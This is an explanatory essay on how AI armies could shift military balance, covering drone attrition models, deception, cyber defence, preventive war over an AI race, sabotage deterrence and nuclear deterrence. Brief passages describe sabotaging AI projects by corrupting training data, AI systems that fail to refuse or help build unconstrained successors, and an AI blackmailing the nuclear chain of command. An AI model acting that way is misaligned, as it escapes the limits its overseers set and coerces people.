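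Price affects fighting strength because a side can buy more of a cheaper weapon. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND team estimated that one of China's crewed J-20 fighters costs as much as 4.7 robot fighters similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone. If the crewed fighter is nine times as effective, the robot side needs three robots per fighter to break even under the square law and nine under the linear law. With 4.7 robots per fighter, the robot side would win under the square law and lose under the linear law.

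Under the square law, the robot side could win while spending less than its enemy. At this price, 950 robots cost as much as 202 crewed fighters, about a third less than the 300 they could defeat. This is new, according to the RAND paper. In the past, a side that relied on mass usually had to spend more overall to make up for its inferior weapons.

Other price estimates favour robots even more. CSIS's *CCA Signals a New Era in AI-Driven Air Combat* quotes Frank Kendall, a former Secretary of the US Air Force, who put the price of a planned robot combat aircraft at $25–30 million, about a tenth of the original estimate for a new crewed fighter. Ten robots for the price of one fighter would beat a ninefold edge in quality under either law, though such an expensive fighter might have a larger edge.

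The figure of nine comes from the RAND team's estimate that in 1945 Germany's Me 262, the first jet fighter in service, was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. The team thinks this is probably about as large an edge as a side can get over a sophisticated opponent. The Me 262 is weak evidence for such a limit, because Germany was short of fuel and trained pilots, and American fighters often caught the jets while they were taking off or landing. The limit also applies only to wars between peers. An AI army fighting a poor state could have a much larger edge. If its aircraft were 100 times as effective, the poor state would need ten times as many to match them, even under the square law.

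The cost of a drone fleet depends on peacetime upkeep and wartime losses as well as purchase price. Drones save money in peacetime because they need no pilots to train and can sit in storage for years. In wartime, if an air force loses 5% of its drones on each flight, a drone makes 20 flights on average, but if it loses half, a drone makes only two. RAND researchers found that reusable drones were much better value than expendable ones in conflicts that required more than a few flights, unless losses stayed high for long periods. Expendable drones are therefore best when a war is short or losses are very high.

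### Replacing losses

Lanchester's basic equations assume that neither side gets reinforcements. Suppose that each of the 950 drones destroys an enemy fighter about once in 100 days, and that each fighter destroys drones at nine times that rate. On the first day, the fighters destroy 27 drones and lose nine or ten of their own aircraft. The drone side would therefore need to build 27 drones that day to keep its force at 950.

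The model can include production by adding a constant number of new units per day to each side's equation. If the two sides start with equal fighting strength, the side with less effective aircraft wins if its advantage in production rate is greater than the square root of the other side's advantage in effectiveness. For example, if one side's aircraft are nine times as effective, the other side must build more than three times as many per day to win. However, a lead in strength grows quickly under the square law, so a factory that opens in the third month may be too late to change the outcome.

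Slow production can also erode a technological lead. Layton, a researcher at Griffith University in Australia, describes how a long war could favour China because American industry can't quickly replace combat losses, so the American lead would shrink as the best weapons ran out.

Defenders have to replace their ammunition too. Hamilton and Ochmanek (2020), in *Operating Low-Cost, Reusable Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Contested Environments*, studied a network of cheap drones over enemy territory. Their preliminary work suggested that if the drones were cheap enough to buy and launch, an attacker could replace them faster than the defender shot them down, until the defender ran out of interceptor missiles.

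Lanchester's laws describe steady shooting, so they don't fit an attack in which hundreds of drones arrive at once. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, pairs these laws with the salvo equations of Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer. In Hughes's model, the damage depends on how many more missiles arrive than the defender can stop. A slightly larger attack can therefore be far more destructive. A base that can stop 40 drones at once takes no hits from 40 and ten from 50.

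### Who gains from mass

Precise mass, a term coined by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, is often presented as good news for weaker states. Under the square law, a side whose aircraft are 4.7 times cheaper but only a ninth as effective needs 64% of its enemy's aircraft budget to match it. If its aircraft are ten times cheaper, it needs 30%.

This works only while the richer side keeps buying expensive aircraft. If both sides buy the same cheap drones, the square law favours the richer side. With twice the budget it has four times the strength, and its 1,000 drones would destroy an enemy's 500 while losing about 134. The richer side is already moving towards cheap drones. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) argues that large numbers of them could help the United States deter or defeat a major power that has larger forces.

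A poorer side might still adapt faster. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) argues that scarcity pushes America's adversaries towards more lethal choices than well-funded Western procurement allows. An army that can't afford a perfect drone may send a crude one to the front and improve it there. This advantage would disappear if the richer side learned to buy weapons the same way.

Many small units also give a commander more ways to divide a force. *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* (Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue, 2021) studies this with a game in which two commanders divide their forces among several battlefields, and the larger force on each battlefield wins it. Suppose there are three battlefields and each side has a total strength of six. One side has two units of strength three, and the other has six units of strength one. The side with small units can put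 four on a battlefield chosen at random and one on each of the others. It then wins two of the three battlefields at least two-thirds of the time.

In the RAND game, this advantage faded as the forces grew, but it persisted at any size when the forces had several kinds of capability whose effects varied by battlefield. In the simplest version of the game, small units therefore help small armies most, but a large AI army would also benefit from them if it could combine many kinds of machine. The game has no real terrain or weapons, and the RAND paper calls for more realistic versions.

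The RAND team expects expensive weapons to keep important roles, and Military Strategy Magazine has published an argument for mixing cheap systems with expensive ones and crewed systems with uncrewed ones. A $50,000 drone might destroy a radar, but finding the radar may take a satellite or a stealth aircraft.

### Hiding and finding

Attrition models usually treat effectiveness as a fixed number, but it depends heavily on whether a side can find its targets. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, which reproduces the RAND report's main findings, explains that AI will make targets easier to find by quickly combining data from many sensors. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms-control official, has warned that such methods could reliably expose even missile launchers and submarines, according to the Arms Control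 Association's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*.

The RAND team thinks better deception could offset much of this. ScienceBlog describes what the team calls "fog of war machines", AI systems that run a whole deception campaign. Such a system would direct swarms of decoys, produce fake radio traffic and time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage. It might also show the enemy some real forces to add to the confusion.

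Suppose an army hides 50 real missile launchers among 450 decoys, and the enemy has 100 missiles. If the enemy can't tell launchers from decoys, its missiles will hit about ten launchers. But if its software can identify 90% of the decoys, only 95 possible targets remain, and the enemy can fire at all of them, including all 50 launchers. Decoys therefore lose most of their value once the enemy learns to recognise them.

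The RAND paper also argues that combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly as the amount of data grows. For example, if three sensors each detect ten vehicles, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the detections. This gives the hider only limited protection, because a program that usually finds a good answer may be enough to aim a missile. The paper's stronger argument is that even a superintelligent AI can't analyse information it doesn't have.

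*Military Deception* (2019), a RAND essay by Edward Geist and Marjory Blumenthal, made the case for deception before the RAND report did, arguing that AI might help hiders as much as finders or more. Geist is also one of the report's seven authors, so the two works aren't independent support for the idea.

Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI Induced Fog of War* (2026) describes generative AI tools, already in development, that imitate radio messages and create false radar, sound and heat signatures. Some of this material is meant to fool machines and might mean nothing to a human. AI systems also make serious mistakes even when no enemy is deceiving them. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran.

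A side without an AI army can hide its forces under nets, build wooden decoys and stop using radios. It can also plant false reports in the public data that an enemy's software reads. But it would struggle to coordinate hundreds of moving decoys, while an AI army could search and deceive on a large scale. Deception may therefore help a weaker side survive longer without making the two sides equal.

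### Central and local command

The RAND team expects armies to keep using mission command, in which senior leaders set goals and local units decide how to reach them. It doesn't expect either of the extremes that AI might seem to favour, which are a single system directing every unit from one headquarters and each swarm making its own decisions.

They argue that commanders are limited mainly by a lack of information, and much less by how fast they can think. A drone above a village may detect that the road is blocked, while headquarters knows that reinforcements are an hour away. AI can help each use the information it has, but neither has both facts unless they can communicate.

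This argument is stronger the more the enemy can jam or cut communications. With fast and secure links, forward units could send nearly everything they see to headquarters, and central control would be more attractive. But links and headquarters are obvious targets. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* warns that China plans to disrupt American decision networks with cyber attacks, electronic attacks and long-range strikes, and recommends smaller staffs that use AI.

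A weaker side can fight an AI army by cutting its communication links, without destroying most of its machines. If losing a few links leaves 950 drones unable to share targets, many of them will stop contributing to the battle, and Lanchester's square law will overstate their strength. An AI army can reduce this weakness by putting more software on each drone, but that makes the drones more expensive.

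### Cyber attack and defence

Attackers in cyberspace currently have an advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders have to protect everything. The RAND team expects AI to help defenders more in the long run, because it could find mistakes in software before release and leave attackers fewer weaknesses to exploit. The team doesn't expect perfect security, because attackers will have AI too. A defender's own AI could also become a way in, since an enemy who took over a program that guards a network might gain access to all of it.

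Defenders would have to remove nearly all the flaws to benefit much. If a program has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one, the attacker is almost certain to find at least one. If AI removes 90 of the flaws, the attacker still has a 65% chance of finding one. The chance falls to 10% only when a single flaw is left.

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, nine that defenders do, and 48 claims about the general character of cyber conflict, then considered how AI might affect each. He found 44 likely effects, some helping attackers and others helping defenders, but no single answer about which side AI favors. He calls his assessments preliminary.

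The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has found that advanced AI models are rapidly getting better at cyber tasks. This doesn't contradict the RAND team's forecast, which is about the long run. The institute's tests show that AI attackers are improving, but they don't measure how much better real networks have become at stopping them. A model that can find flaws for an attacker can also find them for a defender, but the defender then has to fix them on every affected machine, which can take months in a hospital or a power station.

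The advantage may therefore depend on who gets the better AI first. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argues in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that the first side has a large but temporary lead. It can plant hidden access in an enemy's systems and repair its own before others attack them. A side without AI would be most exposed in this early period, especially if it ran old software that nobody still repaired. Later, it could get many of the same fixes from commercial software companies, unless sanctions or the war cut off its updates.

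## Why a side that is falling behind might attack first

Suppose two states claim a territory worth 100. One of them has a 60% chance of winning a war over it, and the war would cost each side 10. The stronger side can expect 50 from fighting (60 minus 10) and the weaker side 30 (40 minus 10). Any peaceful split that gives the stronger side between 50 and 70 is better for both than war. In 1995, the American political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments ever fail to find such a split.

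One of his answers was that governments may disagree about who would win, because each knows things about its own forces that the other doesn't and has reasons to bluff. Another was that they may agree about the odds but have no way to make a deal last. The American political scientist Robert Powell developed this second idea in 2006. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites his paper as the standard example of how a shift in power can cause a war even when both sides are fully informed.

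### A two-period example

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, so 2 in all. One state is declining and the other is rising. If they fight now, the winner keeps the prize for both periods. The declining side has a 60% chance of winning, and the war costs each side 0.1. For the declining side, fighting now is worth

0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1

The declining side's chance of winning a war will fall to 5% in the second period. If it keeps the peace, the most it can get in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period, it could expect only 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 from fighting, so the rising side can keep the peace without offering it anything. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to the declining side over both periods. Fighting now is worth more, so it attacks in the first period.

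War is worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.1, or 0.7, to the rising side. Both sides would be 0.1 better off if they kept the peace and split the total, with 1.2 going to the declining side and 0.8 to the rising side. But the declining side would have to receive 0.2 of its share in the second period, when it is too weak to insist on it. In this simplest form of the commitment problem, the rising side would gladly promise the 0.2 today, and might mean it, but it will have no reason to hand it over when the time comes.

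If the declining side's chance of winning falls only to 30%, it can still get 0.3 − 0.1, or 0.2, in the second period. Peace is then worth up to 1.2, and a settlement is possible. The rising side has to give up at least nine-tenths of the prize in the first period, but it still gets more than it would from war. If the declining side's chance will fall below 20%, no offer is good enough to prevent war.

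The example assumes that both sides know the odds, value the two periods equally and can divide the prize as they like. It also assumes that war settles the matter for good, that the shift is certain, and that the rising side sets the terms in the second period. Changing these assumptions or the numbers can change the result:

| Case | Fighting now | Best possible peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
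| Chance falls to 5% | 1.1 | 1.0 | War |
| Chance falls to 30% | 1.1 | 1.2 | Settlement exists |
| Chance falls to 5%, but war costs 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Nothing to gain from war |
| Chance falls to 5%, but the declining side sets the later terms | 1.1 | 1.15 | Settlement exists |
| Ten periods, and chance falls to 55% after the first | 5.9 | 5.85 | War |

Even the small fall in the last row, from 60% to 55%, is dangerous because the declining side would suffer the loss for nine periods, and the rising side can compensate it only in the first. A lasting shift in power is therefore much more dangerous than a brief one. The row on costs shows that doubling the cost of war is enough to remove the motive to attack. A war that might end in nuclear retaliation could do far more damage than the prize is worth.

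Real leaders also care about things the example leaves out. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* mentions national pride, which could make leaders refuse to trade away any sovereignty, even for a deal that would leave their people better off. A dispute is harder to settle peacefully when a government won't divide what is at stake, whichever way power is shifting.

### An expected lead in AI

Some people expect AI to change the balance of power more than most wars do. If one side is about to acquire an AI army that nobody else can match, its enemy's chance of winning might fall within a few years from, for example, 60% to 5%.

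*The Manhattan Trap* uses this logic to argue against a US race to superintelligence for a decisive military advantage. According to the paper, the advantage would be decisive only if AI improved very fast, because other states could keep up with gradual improvement, or see it coming and interfere in time. The AI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence.

A rival that believed all this might attack American data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. It might use cyber attacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the United States would keep the war limited because it too feared a nuclear exchange. *The Manhattan Trap* calls such attacks pre-emptive, but most theorists would call them preventive.

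The paper considers three ways a race might not provoke the rival to attack. The rival might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then it isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to race against it. The United States might hide its progress, but a huge project leaves traces in energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Or the rival might expect to win, but only if the race is very close, which leaves the leader no time to spare for safety. Good security doesn't help either. If spies can steal the results, the leader loses its lead, and if they can't, the rival has more reason to use force.

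This argument has a gap, because a government might race to finish before its rivals notice what is at stake, and it would then face less risk of attack during the race. The argument is also aimed only at people who already believe in a decisive advantage, and *The Manhattan Trap* doesn't try to show that they are right.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less certain that a rival would attack. They note that superintelligence is still theoretical and that many politicians are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like harmless computer research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Rendall and colleagues think a government might take that risk again to stop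 a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

They also point to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims as its territory. An AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Taiwan may be the most realistic place for a preventive war over AI to start, because a state could cut off its rival's chip supply there without bombing the rival's territory.

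Whether a side that is falling behind attacks first depends largely on what it can see of its rival's progress and whether it believes that progress is a threat. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, expects China to follow American progress closely, because American projects are unlikely to be secure enough to keep Chinese spies out. But IAPS also notes that doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence seems more common among influential people in China than in the United States. China might therefore see American progress clearly without feeling threatened by it.

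### False optimism and fear of surprise attack

A state might also attack first for reasons unrelated to decline. In the territorial dispute at the start, suppose one side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and the other thinks it has a 60% chance. At least one of them is wrong. After subtracting the 10 that each would lose by fighting, the first won't accept less than 60 and the second won't accept less than 50. There is only 100 to divide, so they fight.

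AI could make such mistakes more common. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can count missiles and aircraft but have no good way to count AI, and that tests of what AI systems can do are often inaccurate. One side may also have secretly broken into the other's computer networks, so that the victim enters a confrontation without knowing how weak it is. The intruder can't correct the mistake without risking its access, because proving that it has access would show the victim what to repair.

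A side might also attack first because it fears a surprise attack. Suppose the territory is worth 100, war would bring each side losses worth 10, and whichever side strikes first has an 80% chance of winning. Each side can then expect 70 from striking first, and no division of the territory gives both that much. If striking first gave only a 55% chance, each could expect 45, so both would do better with an even split. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make governments quick to fire in a crisis. Machines that act faster than people can think would probably add to this pressure.

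These causes of war need different remedies. Better information can correct false optimism, and forces that can survive an attack reduce the fear of a surprise attack. Neither remedy solves the commitment problem. Better information could make that problem worse if it convinced the declining side that it would be helpless in five years.

### Why leaders might hold back

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash at RAND, offers a framework for judging when states would go to war over *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. *Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't*, a 2025 essay by Burdette, Karl Mueller and colleagues, makes the case against alarm. Its main points on preventive war are that leaders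 may doubt that AI will greatly shift the balance of power, and that an attack is risky and may fail.

The two-period example suggests how much doubt is enough to prevent war. The declining side thinks its chance of winning will either fall to 5% or stay the same. If the rising side offers it the whole prize in the first period, a settlement is possible as long as the declining side is less than 80% sure of the fall. If the rising side offers only four-fifths of the prize, the declining side will fight once it is more than 40% sure. Doubt is therefore more likely to prevent war when the rising side offers more.

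The risk of failure matters as much. The war in the example is decisive, but a raid on data centres might only delay the rival. The declining side gets 0.5 in the second period if the raid prevents the shift, and nothing if it doesn't. A raid with an even chance of success is therefore worth 0.25, and isn't worth making if the losses from retaliation would be greater than that.

Patell and Guest place RAND's Burdette and colleagues among those who consider preventive war least likely, and Hendrycks and colleagues among those who consider it most likely. RAND's case seems stronger for now, because few governments have acted as if they expected AI to leave them helpless. But governments' beliefs can change faster than their armies, and one public demonstration of an AI weapon might remove much of their doubt about this threat in a week. A government that fears for its survival may take a risk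 it would otherwise refuse.

Some doubt about the weapon would probably remain. According to a summary by Rendall and colleagues, Fearon himself argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

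Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War. Each major power expects its rivals to disable any AI project that could let it dominate them, so none of them tries to start one.

A state's attacks would escalate in steps, beginning with spying on the project. The state might then bribe or blackmail an employee to damage the training data, or have hackers quietly degrade the model during training. Next, it would launch open cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply. If that failed, it could fire missiles at the data centre, and finally it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

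Hendrycks and colleagues believe this situation already exists, because AI projects are hard to protect. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage it during construction, and hackers and disloyal employees would still be a threat after it opened.

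In the two-period example, MAIM prevents the fall from 60% to 5%. The rising side expects to lose its project, so it doesn't start it, and the declining side has no reason to fight. But this works only if both sides know what would trigger an attack. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but the trigger for MAIM would be a step in a research programme, and the states involved might not agree on which step is dangerous or whether anyone has taken it.

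Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without human help. They distinguish this from research in which AI only assists people. A laboratory could move gradually from the second to the first, handing over 30% of the work, then 60%, then 90%. Satellite images would show the same buildings and power lines throughout. A state that attacked at 30% would be starting a conflict over ordinary research, but if it waited until 90%, it might be too late.

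They suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. AI inspectors might examine the code on site and report only whether a project broke the rules, without revealing its secrets, though they admit that this is speculative. Reliable inspections would also make a treaty more practical, and the lack of verification is one of their reasons for rejecting a voluntary halt to AI development. They would answer that states would still break a treaty unless someone threatened force.

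Secret sabotage also makes a poor warning. Training a large model is unpredictable even without interference, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that this helps to disguise an attack. But a victim that thinks a failure was an accident learns nothing about its rival's resolve and will try again. A side might also mistake a real accident for sabotage and retaliate.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to limiting AI through threats of war between the major powers and recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead. MAIM may also offer little to most sides without AI armies. A small state without skilled hackers or long-range missiles can't threaten an American or Chinese data centre, so it would have to rely on another great power to do so.

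### Promises of restraint

The rising side could instead try to reassure its rivals. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They call this strategy *restraint*. A private assurance requires no sacrifice, so an aggressive government would give one too. They therefore look at costly signals, which do require sacrifice, and at ways to make an attack impossible.

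In one model, the declining side doesn't know whether its rival is restrained or aggressive. The rival can send a costly signal, and the declining side then decides whether to attack. If it doesn't attack, the rival gains a decisive advantage and decides whether to use it.

Suppose an aggressive state would gain 10 by dominating its rivals and lose 5 in a preventive war. If it gives up 3 in a goodwill gesture and avoids the war, it ends up with 7. A restrained state would make the same gesture, because losing 3 is better than losing 5. Since both kinds of state would make the gesture, and the aggressive one has more to gain from it, the declining side can't use it to tell them apart.

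A penalty for breaking the promise would work better. If the aggressive state would lose at least 10 by using its advantage, it has nothing to gain and keeps its word. A penalty that large is hard to find. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if the country benefited. Foreign governments usually punish broken promises by refusing to cooperate later, but a state that dominated them might not need their cooperation.

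The *power-shift problem* is that a promise has to hold in a future where the state making it is far stronger, and where a sum that looks huge today may be trivial. The *type-shift problem* is that the government or its aims may change. A restrained president can leave office a year after making the promise, or become more ambitious as domination gets easier. Even if rivals knew a government's present aims perfectly, they would not know what a later government will want.

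One of their more promising ideas is for a country to keep something valuable where another country could take it. The United States could keep many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, and the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. An aggressive United States might retake the chips by force, but it would then have to attack the host and its main target at the same time, which is harder than attacking the target alone.

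Changes to American law could also help a little. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, which would make it harder for a president to act alone. The law would need to cover attacks by AI weapons, which might involve no troops and be over in a day. A bill proposed in 2014 might not cover them, because it defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. New rules for AI weapons could also frighten rivals by suggesting that the weapons were nearly ready.

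A *foreclosure guarantee* goes further and makes it very difficult or impossible for a state to attack its rivals. For example, a state might build only AI systems that can't design devastating weapons, or that refuse to. This would solve both problems, because it would not matter how strong the state became or who governed it. But developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to check every AI system they knew about and make sure there were no secret ones. An AI system that did only harmless science might still discover something with military uses, and one that respected the limits might help build a successor that didn't.

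Patell and Guest also discuss *active shields*, weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Their owner might fake an attack to make them fire, and an enemy might keep them from detecting a real one. A simpler version would stop working when it crossed a border. It would only have to detect its own location, which is easier to check than who started a war.

If the declining side already doubts that it is in danger, a modest signal of restraint from the United States might be enough to prevent an attack, even if the signal isn't perfectly credible. To feel threatened, the declining side must believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that the United States would use it to destroy other countries' independence. A government that is 80% sure of each is only about 51% sure of all three, if they are statistically independent.

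The promise might not have to last forever either, because rivals may expect to catch up. But a state that expects to lose its advantage has a reason to use it while it can. Patell and Guest include this incentive in one version of their model, where an aggressive state fears that not using its advantage will let a rival catch up.

### Preserving a balance

All these promises concern what a state does after gaining an overwhelming lead. It may be easier to prevent the lead. In the two-period example, anything that keeps the declining side's later chance of winning at 20% or more makes a settlement possible.

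One proposal, *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, would build mechanisms into AI chips to enforce agreed rules. For example, the chips might block the training of a model above a certain size unless both sides had approved it. An agreement enforced this way would be harder to break than one enforced by reputation. Patell and Guest cite work by Aarne and Petrie on how such mechanisms could preserve an international balance of power, even if one country would otherwise get far ahead.

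The technology might take several years to develop, and it would have to cover enough chips to be effective. A country with a secret stock of unrestricted chips could cheat. The leading side would also have to give up an advantage it might consider its best protection, so it would probably want something in return, such as inspections of its rival's data centres.

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that both sides could want such a deal. If racing risks war or the loss of control over AI, each side would rather hold back, as long as the other does too. In the paper's example game, both sides score 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, one side scores 2 and the other 0. The printed table gives the 2 to the side that holds back, which must be a mistake, because holding back would then always be the better choice. If the side that races gets the 2 instead, each side should hold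 back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will.

Those scores are only illustrative, and the result depends on how dangerous the leaders think racing is. A government confident of winning the race and controlling its AI might value victory at more than 10. It would then race even if it were sure its rival would hold back, so verification alone would not change its mind.

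A state that can't get an agreement can still try to make itself harder to defeat. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States, whether it is ahead or behind, make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI weapons. A weaker state could do the same on a smaller scale, with spare communication links, hidden launchers and weapons that don't depend on networks. In the example, raising the weaker state's later chance of winning from 5% to 20% would be enough to make peace as good as war for it, and it wouldn't have to trust its rival's promises.

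## Whether nuclear weapons still protect the weaker side

To deter an invasion, a weaker state with nuclear weapons needs only a good chance of destroying some of its enemy's cities if it loses the war. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a great-power ally. Now it can deter an invasion by itself, as James Fearon writes in his essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that AI won't end this protection.

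Fearon draws on Thomas Schelling, an American economist who argued in the 1960s that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. A drone swarm might destroy every North Korean tank, but that wouldn't stop a missile launched from a hundred miles behind the tanks.

Fearon compares earlier great-power wars to wrestling matches, which depend on strength, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can bid higher even if it is much weaker. Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him. But few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a strip of border land, and Fearon accepts that AI could help an attacker seize such land even from a nuclear state. *Revisiting the stability–instability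 paradox in AI-enabled warfare* warns that low-level aggression between nuclear-armed states makes unintended nuclear use more likely.

Once its army has lost, a side with neither nuclear weapons nor an AI army can't punish the victor as a nuclear power could. Weisiger expects AI to widen the gap between armies that use it well and those that don't. An ally's nuclear guarantee may help, but only if the ally is willing to risk its own cities. The weaker side could also try to build a bomb. Fearon thinks AI might make nuclear or at least radiological weapons easier to acquire, so the spread of AI armies could give more states both a reason to seek such weapons and a means of getting them.

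Nuclear weapons protect a weaker state only while it can still retaliate after a surprise attack. Its enemy might prevent this by finding its submarines, tracking its mobile launchers, disabling its command systems or shooting down its missiles. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment think tank and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, said they think AI would help with each of these, but probably not enough to prevent retaliation. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper, and that a state with a large lead could then pursue several of these methods at once.

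### Finding submarines

A missile submarine can stay submerged for months. Radar is almost useless underwater, so navies rely mainly on sound, which the sea distorts and other noise drowns out. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

AI could combine faint clues to find submarines, such as a sound, a small magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, and a wake that satellite radar picks up on the surface. Pimpale would add satellites with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and which he says can detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. That depth looks optimistic for a satellite, since NASA's lidar satellite ICESat-2 has measured the seabed only to about 40 metres, in very clear water. Pimpale also expects satellites to lose track of submarines, so underwater drones would have to follow the submarines continuously.

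The number of drones needed to track submarines is a serious obstacle. If a drone could detect a quiet submarine 5 kilometres away, it would cover about 79 square kilometres. Watching an area of ocean the size of Europe, about 10 million square kilometres, would take at least 127,000 drones. Most underwater drones also have short endurance and can't communicate far without revealing themselves. A state would need fewer drones if they waited outside enemy ports and followed each submarine as it left, but the enemy guards those waters.

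The defender can jam or sabotage the sensors used to find its submarines, or play recorded submarine noise through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China can also keep their submarines close to home, behind their own sensor networks. Fearon reports a suggestion that Russia could put submarines in Lake Baikal, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters.

Submarine tracking has had a temporary breakthrough before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But Winter-Levy says the advantage was never large enough for a complete disarming strike. He cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

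### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which hide under nets and bridges and move at night or under cloud. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. AI is well suited to searching this material for the trucks, and China's military parades provide plenty of pictures of the launchers for training. Satellite radar works at night and through cloud, so a large constellation of radar satellites would remove some of the trucks' cover.

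An attacker that loses sight of a truck has to bombard everywhere it could have gone. If the truck can drive in any direction, the number of warheads needed is roughly

(speed × delay ÷ blast radius)²

where the delay runs from the last sighting to the explosion. Suppose the truck drives at 60 kilometres an hour and a warhead destroys any truck within 3 kilometres. A delay of 30 minutes means about 100 warheads for one truck, ten minutes means 11, and five minutes means three. Faster analysis could therefore make an attack affordable. But the missile's flight is part of the delay, and AI can't shorten it much, although the missile might receive a new position on the way.

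By the same formula, a truck that drives twice as fast takes four times as many warheads to destroy, which helps the defender. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that many other countermeasures, such as covering roads with netting or building dummy trucks, need no advanced technology. In a crisis, the defender could also attack satellites to open gaps in coverage, but this would be highly provocative.

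### Disabling command systems

An attacker could also try to stop the order to retaliate. The American nuclear command network has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and command centres. AI could find flaws in such a network's software and help locate mobile command posts. AI would do little against a bunker 700 metres underground, which can survive a direct nuclear hit.

Winter-Levy considers cyber attack the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, but also the hardest to assess. Keeping a network off the internet doesn't fully protect it. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, which had no internet connection. But an attacker can't test its program on the real network without risking discovery, and a replica is only as accurate as the attacker's intelligence about the network. Fearon adds that damage to communications would be temporary,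 so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the network recovered. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in the chain of command, but he suspects nuclear weapons wouldn't be among the worst problems in such a world.

States also prepare for losing contact with their leaders. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may order retaliation. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. Because the letter is already aboard, an attacker couldn't change it even by disabling every computer in London.

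### Missile defence

A land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly from Russia or China to the United States, at about 20 times the speed of sound. American defences could probably stop a single missile but would do much worse against a large salvo. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is considering a system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

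AI could predict a missile's path, help tell warheads from decoys, and perhaps design lighter interceptors. But it needs good data on an enemy's decoys to recognize them, and the enemy can hide that data or stage misleading tests.

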